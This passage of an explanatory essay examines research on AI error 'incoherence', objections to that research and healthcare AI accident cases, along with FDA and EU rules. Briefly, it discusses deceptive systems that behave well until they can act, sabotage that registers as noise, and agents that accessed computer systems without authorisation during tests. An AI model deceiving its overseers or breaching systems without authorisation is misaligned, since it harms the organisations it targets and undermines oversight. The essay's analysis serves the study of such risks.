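A model that picks evenly among all four options is wrong three times in four, so its error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a squared bias of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, so the incoherence is 0.5. The table adds a model that is usually right:

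| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among all four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the last row always makes the same mistake when it errs, yet it is the most "incoherent" of the three. If a model picks B in a share q of its runs and A in the rest, its error is 2q, its squared bias is 2q², and its incoherence is 1 − q. Almost any rare error therefore counts as random under this measure, even if it always takes the same form.

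The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and the broader MMLU), software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question. For the exam questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. Their main charts use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave the same pattern.

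### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task and with every model, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two groups. On GPQA, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a much larger share of their error was due to variance.

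The results for larger models were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on the easy questions. On the hardest ones they were more incoherent, because their bias had fallen faster than their variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, while a large one has 0.1 and 0.2. The large model's total error is less than a third of the small model's, but its incoherence is 67%, compared with 40% for the small model.

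The researchers found the same thing in a simpler setting. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias did not change. In the four-option example, averaging ten answers from the model that picks evenly would cut its error from 1.5 to about 0.83, while the model that always picks B would still have an error of 2. Averaging is also impractical for a system that acts in the world, since it often can't undo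 an action and try again.

*The Hot Mess of AI* predicts from these results that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The researchers' example is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They conclude that safety research should focus relatively more on the risk of people training systems towards badly chosen goals, and relatively less on the risk of a perfect optimiser with a goal of its own.

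The models in the experiment are now more than a year old, but newer models still behave erratically. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. It measured success rates separately from reliability, which includes behaving the same way from run to run, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of failures from which it rarely recovers.

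### Objections and the researchers' replies

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* sharply criticizes the paper's abstract for saying that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The post calls this technically true but selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth, which was the hardest.

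A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the results for Claude and the OpenAI models showed no clear relationship with model size. One of the researchers replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and their blog post now calls the relationship "inconsistent", which seems fair. The prediction about industrial accidents therefore has to rest almost entirely on the results for longer reasoning.

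The post's other main objection is to the word "incoherent". In ordinary English it describes someone confused or self-defeating, but in the paper it means only that variance makes up a large share of the error, however small the error is. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the paper's definition, this model's errors are almost completely incoherent, but it hardly ever makes any. The label is therefore no reason to think the model could not pursue a harmful goal. The definition would also count a broken program that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent.

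The researchers accepted part of this. One of them wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The team then revised the blog post to refer to "error incoherence" and to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", but the abstract still contains the prediction.

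The researchers conceded less about whether the experiments reveal anything about goals. According to the post, the smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the target because they were unable to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else. One of the researchers answered that simple measurements that change predictably with size are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. That is reasonable for the quantity being measured, but a trend in how erratic exam answers are would tell us little about what a model is trying to do, even if the trend had been clear.

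Another critic doubted that longer reasoning makes models erratic. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, whichever model was answering. One of the researchers' results fits this suspicion. When they deliberately raised the limit on how much a model could reason, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning caused erratic answers, incoherence should have risen. It is probably better to treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that the model is in difficulty. A hospital could still use that sign, for example by having a person check such answers.

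A model can make the same mistake every time, so more errors don't necessarily mean higher incoherence. A model that wrongly picks B in half its runs makes five times as many errors as one that does so in a tenth of them, but by the formula above its incoherence is lower, 0.5 compared with 0.9. One commenter was therefore wrong to argue that the link between difficulty and incoherence is trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

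The measure may also lump together failures that need different remedies. Suppose an AI assistant prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The assistant may have read about the allergy at the start of a long record and lost track of it 200 pages later. The allergy may have been in another hospital's file, which the assistant could have opened but didn't. Or the assistant may have taken the allergy into account and followed a senior doctor's order anyway. A critic who proposed a similar division suggested how to distinguish these cases. If repeating the allergy just before the decision fixes the error, the assistant had lost track of it. If giving the assistant an explicit way to ask for more information fixes the error, it had failed to look. Any remaining error is a fault in how the assistant weighs competing considerations.

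The critic expects that losing track explains most of the incoherence in the paper but hasn't run the test. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives this some support. It analyses more than 3,100 runs of AI agents and reports that the main problems as tasks get longer are forgetting and errors in planning the smaller steps. Early planning errors also carry over into later actions. But *The Horizon Gap* reports that the breakdowns in the vending-machine test had no clear connection with the model's working memory filling up. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and a reminder about the allergy would not help an assistant that had planned badly from the start.

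### Consistent errors without a hostile aim

Hägele and colleagues describe an incoherence of 0, where every error is systematic, as "analogous to classic misalignment risk". The pneumonia network that treated asthma as protective would score 0, because it always predicted the same risk for the same patient and so its errors had no variance. But it had no aim and only reproduced a pattern in its training data. Consistent error is therefore no evidence that a system is pursuing a harmful goal.

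The paper's definition of bias covers this kind of fault, although the headline measure does not show it. The researchers divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between the model's behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. The asthma rule belongs to the second part, as does the care score that predicted spending instead of illness. The researchers believed that their own tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, because exam questions have answer keys and software has tests. That makes the measurements clean, but it leaves out the source of error that did the most damage in those two medical cases. The researchers expect this second gap to dominate wherever people have specified the training goal badly, since the other errors shrink as models improve.

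Language models vary from run to run, but they can also be consistently wrong. ChatGPT Health underrated the same asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. If all 28 gave the same wrong answer and the other four were right, the incoherence is only 12.5%. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which AI models had to follow a path through an image and give a sequence of eight colours. A huge number of wrong sequences were possible, but when two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

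Making models larger does not seem to remove consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions and collected the model's default answer and 15 random answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. This matches what *The Hot Mess of AI* found on easy questions, where the errors that remain in larger models are mostly consistent, although the two papers may appear to contradict each other.

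These errors also escape a popular check, in which software asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. When Tan and colleagues tested such a method on four models, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse. A majority vote can even increase the error rate. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 11 answers will be wrong about 75% of the time.

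Asking a different model is more promising. A large Llama model from Meta consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better error detector, which adds evidence from inside a second model. However, the method depends on the two models having different weaknesses. A doctor comparing several of the pneumonia models would have found that they agreed, because they had learned the asthma pattern from the same records.

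### Evidence of a goal

Erratic failures might still be reassuring. The worry about hidden goals usually assumes that a system's abilities will develop faster than its makers' control over its goals. One commenter on the LessWrong post reasoned that such a system would use its abilities to get the same result every time, so its failures should look alike. If the failures of powerful systems turned out to be mostly random, that would be at least slight evidence against this worry.

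Such a result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a deliberate strategy can register as noise. A system that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way, and did the other nine properly would have an incoherence of 0.9. Another commenter noted that acting unpredictably is often the best strategy, as in many games. Another objection in the critical post is that the paper almost ignores deceptive systems, which would behave well until they had a chance to get what they wanted. One of the researchers replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody asked for. That is correct if the measurements include situations in which the system acts on its goal, but a test in which it behaved well would record no errors.

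A more direct test of whether a system has a goal is to block its route to a result and see whether it finds another. The pneumonia network could not do this, because if someone deleted asthma from a patient's record, it would just calculate a different risk. An agent that can take many actions in a row could try another route. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that AI models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or tests. Conduct that looks like an attack can therefore occur without a human attacker.

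An intrusion of this kind is an accident if no person intended the harm, but the targeted organisation needs much the same defences as it would against a criminal. An agent's repeated attempts to get round a barrier are better evidence that it has a goal than any number of identical wrong answers. They are still not evidence of hostility, because the agent may only be pursuing the task people gave it, with the damage to others as a side effect.

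## Could these failures have been foreseen, and which checks would have caught them

A fairly cheap check would probably have revealed the fault in most of the seven accident cases:

| Case | Mechanism | Who could have known beforehand | How it came to light | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network | Intensive care made asthma look protective | Doctors who admitted these patients | A readable rule from another program | Switch asthma from "no" to "yes" and watch the predicted risk |
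| Epic sepsis alert | The score rose after doctors had started to act | Epic, which chose the inputs and the label | Tests by outside researchers | Count only scores from before the first treatment order |
| Mia in Aberdeen | New scanner software raised the AI's scores | Anyone who ran Mia on images from both software versions | Researchers plotted recalls for each machine | A regular tally of scores for each machine |
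| Colonoscopy | Doctors may search less well when the AI is off | Nobody for certain | A before-and-after comparison | Measure detection without AI before and after its arrival |
| Medical chatbots | Users leave out facts, and models underrate some emergencies | Developers who tested with the public | Outside studies with volunteers and written cases | A few hundred trial conversations with volunteers |
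| TruDi | Disputed | Depends on the cause | Injury reports and lawsuits | Touch a known landmark (tracking); compare labels with a specialist's outline (AI) |
| Cruise | The software misjudged where the impact was | Cruise, in general terms | The car's recordings | Simulate each post-crash manoeuvre with a person under the car |

### Unknown, unexamined or ignored

Perrow thought designers could never rule out accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

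Some of their examples are strong. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned that cold weather made a launch failure more likely, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure and went ahead despite the warnings. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt its bond holdings. The bank changed assumptions in its risk model in response, and about two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed it. In medicine, most pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are far less accurate on darker skin. Researchers in earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the FDA issued a formal alert only in 2021.

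But the paper also contains some support for Perrow. On one shuttle flight, a crack turned an electronic component into a different kind of component, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently. It seems unlikely that anyone had ignored a warning about this failure.

Starting from disasters can also make a warning look clearer than it was. Suppose engineers at a company write 200 memos about possible hazards over ten years, and one of those hazards kills somebody. Investigators will find the memo and it will look damning, but before the death it was one of 200. To show that managers ignored a hazard, investigators need evidence that the warning stood out at the time. Many disasters may lack such evidence, but it exists for Challenger, where engineers objected to launching in specific conditions, and for Silicon Valley Bank, which reacted to the warning by altering the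 model.

In most of the seven cases, it seems the failure could have been foreseen but nobody checked for it. Doctors in Pittsburgh knew that pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care, Epic knew that antibiotic orders were among its model's inputs, and somebody in Aberdeen knew when each scanner got new software. The people who knew these facts either didn't see why they mattered to the model or weren't testing it. The missing test for chatbots was cheap, since the Oxford researchers paid their 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total.

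Many organisations kept using the original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study, although it had become a known hazard. Some may have tested it on their own patients and been satisfied, but it is probably the best match among the seven for Kroll and colleagues' argument. The care score that predicted spending fits less well, because taking the hazard seriously did not help its developers recognise it. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of label was hiding it.

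The colonoscopy case belongs in the unknown category because researchers still disagree about whether the loss of skill is real. Even so, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Kroll and colleagues cite, had given a general warning that people who merely back up a machine become worse at taking over from it. TruDi can't be categorized until someone establishes the cause. One lawsuit alleges that the surgeon warned Acclarent about unresolved problems. If that is true, the company ignored a known hazard, but Reuters could not verify the allegation.

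The Cruise accident was easier to foresee in general terms than in detail. Almost nobody would have predicted the exact combination of the other car, the raised leg and the mislabelled map, but an engineer could have listed "the car moves off while somebody is underneath it" as a hazard in the first week of the project. In hindsight, the exact combination looks as obvious as the general hazard. Foreseeing the general hazard is enough for prevention, though, because a car that stays still after a collision is safe regardless of the leg's position or the map's labels.

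Cruise is also the only one of the seven that looks much like Perrow's kind of accident, in which several small problems combine too fast for anyone to step in. The faults in the pneumonia, sepsis and Aberdeen models each had a single main cause and would have recurred every day. This supports the view that most such failures are preventable, but only moderately, because a list of known cases leaves out failures nobody has noticed.

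### A hazard analysis of the sepsis alert

Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats a system as a set of parts that control each other and receive feedback. Analysts look for states that would lead to harm under bad conditions, then change the design so that the system cannot enter those states or, failing that, gets out of them. They do not estimate probabilities, which Leveson considers unknowable.

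A hospital team that applied STPA to a sepsis alert would begin by listing the losses it wants to prevent, such as death from sepsis that nobody treated in time, or harm to a patient whose nurse was busy with false alarms. The team would then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a patient with sepsis whom nobody is treating or watching closely.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. The vendor chooses the inputs, managers set the threshold, the software alerts a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor treats the patient. Feedback comes through test results and the patient's record. In the original Epic model, one arrow would run from the doctor's antibiotic order to the score, so the diagram would show that the score was partly based on what doctors had already decided. If the vendor kept the inputs secret, the team could not finish the diagram,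 but would know what to ask before signing a contract.

The team then takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the alert, the results might look like this:

| Unsafe alert | Possible cause | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when the patient has sepsis | Nobody suspects an infection, so the record contains few tests or orders | Keep routine checks for patients without an alert |
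| Given when the patient does not have sepsis | Other illnesses produce the same signs | Send alerts to one trained nurse who screens them |
| Too late | The score depends on treatment orders | Remove those orders from the inputs |
| Stopped too soon | A nurse silences the alert and the patient gets worse | Sound it again if the score keeps rising |

Leveson prefers changes like removing the treatment orders, which eliminates a cause without adding a part. A screening nurse is an extra part, and Perrow would point out that ward staff may become less watchful once they know someone else is checking. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson. They think an added control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but not if they add it as an afterthought and let it diverge from the model.

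STPA mainly takes staff time, perhaps several days for a few clinicians and someone who understands the software. It needs no patient data, so a hospital can do it before buying anything. Its main limitation is that it doesn't estimate how often a failure will happen. The team would know that the alert could miss sepsis, but not that it would miss two-thirds of the cases. It also covers only what the team thinks to put in the diagram, so in Aberdeen it would have helped only if the team had remembered that scanners get software updates.

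Kroll and colleagues recommend Leveson's approach but consider it an open question whether it works for software that learns its behaviour from examples. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will treat passing it as proof that the system is safe.

### Local validation

A hospital can learn how often an alert is wrong by running the software on its own past records, as the Michigan researchers did. Staff have to cut off each record at the moment of the prediction, so that the software can't use later test results and diagnoses, and decide beforehand what counts as a correct alert. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would have about 130 cases in a year's records. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within about eight percentage points, which would be precise enough to show that the original Epic model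 was not worth buying.

Results from other hospitals are not a good substitute for testing a system where it will be used. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a study by Zech and colleagues of neural networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai (34.2% of which showed pneumonia) and the NIH Clinical Center (1.2%). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospital systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

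The network could score well partly by recognising where an image came from. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system were right more than 99.9% of the time for NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture helped identify the system, but most parts of the image contained clues. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their lungs looked like, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test.

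Testing within a single hospital removes most of this shortcut, because when every image comes from the same place, the model can't use the place to tell sick patients from healthy ones. This is a good reason for each buyer to run its own test and to be suspicious of a single AUC calculated from several hospitals' pooled data.

Local validation costs less than a trial, but someone has to review charts to establish which patients were actually ill, and a small hospital may have too few staff and cases to do this. Local validation would not have revealed the asthma fault, because the hospital's records reflect the same protective treatment. It also cannot show how staff respond to alerts or how the system will perform after the next scanner upgrade.

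### Silent running

In silent running, the software scores current patients, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Staff later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Hospitals ran the old Epic model this way while researchers tested the revised one.

Silent running can reveal some problems that tests on old records cannot. A laboratory result may reach the software an hour later than the time in the record suggests, or a new scanner may be sending images of a kind that no archive contains. A few days of silent running in Aberdeen would have shown that Mia was recommending recall for almost half of the women. Acclarent could have tested its labelling in a similar way, by storing the labels from ordinary operations and having specialists check them afterwards.

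The drawback is delay, since the hospital with 130 sepsis cases a year would need the whole year to collect as many as it already has in its archive. If the software is good, patients go without its help in the meantime. A shorter period is probably sensible where the archive test has gone well and the remaining question is whether the connection works.

Silent running cannot test for alert fatigue, automation bias or deskilling, because nobody acts on the output. It would also miss the asthma fault, for the same reason local validation would. It works poorly for chatbots because what a user types next depends on the previous answer, so a hidden chatbot can be tested on opening messages but not on a conversation.

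### Staged rollout with stopping rules

Suppose 100 hospitals buy software with a serious fault that takes a month to notice. If all of them switch it on together, patients are exposed for 100 hospital-months, compared with five if only five hospitals start first. The drawback is that the other 95 wait a month for software that may be sound. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a security program in 2024 that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Releasing the update to a small group first would have limited the damage.

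The first sites should differ in their equipment and patients, since five similar hospitals may all miss the same failure. The hospitals also need to write down what they will measure, which result will make them stop, and who has the authority to stop. They should do this before starting, because the pressure to continue is greatest once money and reputations are committed. Before the Challenger launch, people were able to object, but no agreed rule gave their objection the power to stop it.

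Large internet companies already use a version of this. Their reliability engineers and managers agree on how much a service may fail, and they delay new features when failures exceed that limit. Managers can usually override the rule, but Kroll and colleagues report that doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. They add that the arrangement depends on leaders who value a reputation for reliability. A hospital whose managers have promised savings from AI may find the arrangement harder to maintain.

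A stopping rule can also be too sensitive. If staff check results every week and stop the system at any result that chance would produce only 2.5% of the time, a good system has a 73% chance of being stopped at least once in a year (1 − 0.975⁵²). People will soon learn to override such a rule. If staff stop only at results that chance would produce 0.135% of the time, the figure falls to about 7%, but they will be slower to notice a modest decline.

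Staged rollout works best for faults that are frequent and appear quickly. It would miss a rise in interval cancers, which takes years to measure, and a rare combination of events like the one in the Cruise accident. It can also miss failures that depend on how many systems are in use, since a dozen Waymo cars at dark traffic lights would not have overwhelmed the remote staff.

### A rehearsed return to manual work

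All these checks depend on somebody being able to switch the AI off. A hospital can test this by turning the AI off for a morning at an announced time, having staff work without it, and recording what goes wrong. Software companies go further and deliberately break parts of a live service to see whether it recovers. Hospitals can hardly do that with patients, but they can do it on a simulated ward.

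MASAI's sorting rule for breast screening removes about 45% of readings, so a programme that had let its spare radiologists go would have to do 82% more readings on the day it switched the AI off. Its written plan might be to return to double reading, but only a rehearsal or a check of the rota would show that it no longer had enough radiologists. In San Francisco, a drill with hundreds of simultaneous requests would probably have exposed the backlog before the power cut.

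Rehearsals take staff time, and patients lose the AI's help while it is off. Rehearsals also don't reveal that a working system is wrong, so they must be paired with a way of detecting faults. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes thresholds for escalating a problem and a plan for rolling software back. A rollback would have been useless in Aberdeen, though, because the AI there had never changed. No manual fallback could have helped the woman under the Cruise car, because the car moved again almost as soon as it stopped.

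### What the FDA reviews

US law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation if it meets four conditions, and the FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must use ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test. It must give recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

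A sepsis alarm fails these conditions, and the guidance lists it by name as a device. The FDA does not accept that anyone making a critical, urgent decision has time to review the basis of the advice, and it notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. It also recommends a plain description of the method, the data and the test results, even if the software is proprietary. A score with secret inputs would have trouble meeting the conditions even if the decision was not urgent.

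The revision relaxed some of the rules. The FDA will not enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This can cover a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not one that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. It also reports that the agency removed most of the wording that automatically made software for urgent decisions fail the condition about recommendations. This makes little difference to sepsis alarms, which the FDA still lists as devices.

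In practice, many sepsis tools have operated as general decision-support software without FDA review, according to MedCity News (2026), and the guidance is not binding. Bayesian Health became the first company to receive FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency received the application in March 2025 and cleared it on 30 April 2026, nearly 14 months later. Suchi Saria, Bayesian Health's founder, told MedCity News that the work with the FDA had taken years and included agreeing on definitions of sepsis, testing the system in different hospitals, and evaluating missed cases and alert fatigue. Outside researchers did much of this work for the original Epic model after hundreds of hospitals had started using it.

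Software that advises patients directly also meets the definition of a device, but the FDA says it will keep its existing policies, under which it does not enforce the rules for some products. The regulatory status of products like ChatGPT Health is therefore unclear. No device on the FDA's September 2026 list used generative AI, so no chatbot of this kind had completed a review by then.

### The EU's postponed duties

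Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems include managing risks, keeping automatic logs and designing for effective human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, and many of the technical standards they are meant to follow do not exist yet.

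The duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed keeping these devices under the AI Act but exempting them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. The Commission could still add specific rules later. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the coming revision of EU device law to settle how the two sets of rules fit together.

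If companies sold all seven systems today, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| Case | FDA review | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network | Probably, since doctors could not review its reasoning | Probably from August 2028 |
| Epic sepsis alert | Yes | Probably from August 2028 |
| Mia | Yes, because it analyses images | From August 2028 |
| Colonoscopy AI | Yes, because it analyses images | From August 2028 |
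| Medical chatbots | Unclear | Only if the maker intends a medical use |
| TruDi | Yes | From August 2028 |
| Cruise | No, cars fall under NHTSA | Mostly no, cars have their own approval law |

The care score is harder to classify because it was used to choose patients for a support programme, not to diagnose anyone. It may therefore fall outside the FDA's rules, but the EU's category for access to essential services might include it.

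Most of these failures would have happened even if a rule had covered the system. The pneumonia network's results on held-out patients would have impressed a reviewer. Mia's fault appeared when someone else's product changed. A colonoscopy system can meet every specification while the doctor's unaided skill declines. The FDA had cleared versions of TruDi in 2020 and 2023. The EU's logging requirement might have made the most difference in that case if the logs had included the instrument's displayed position, because investigators could then have checked what the surgeon saw when the arteries were injured.
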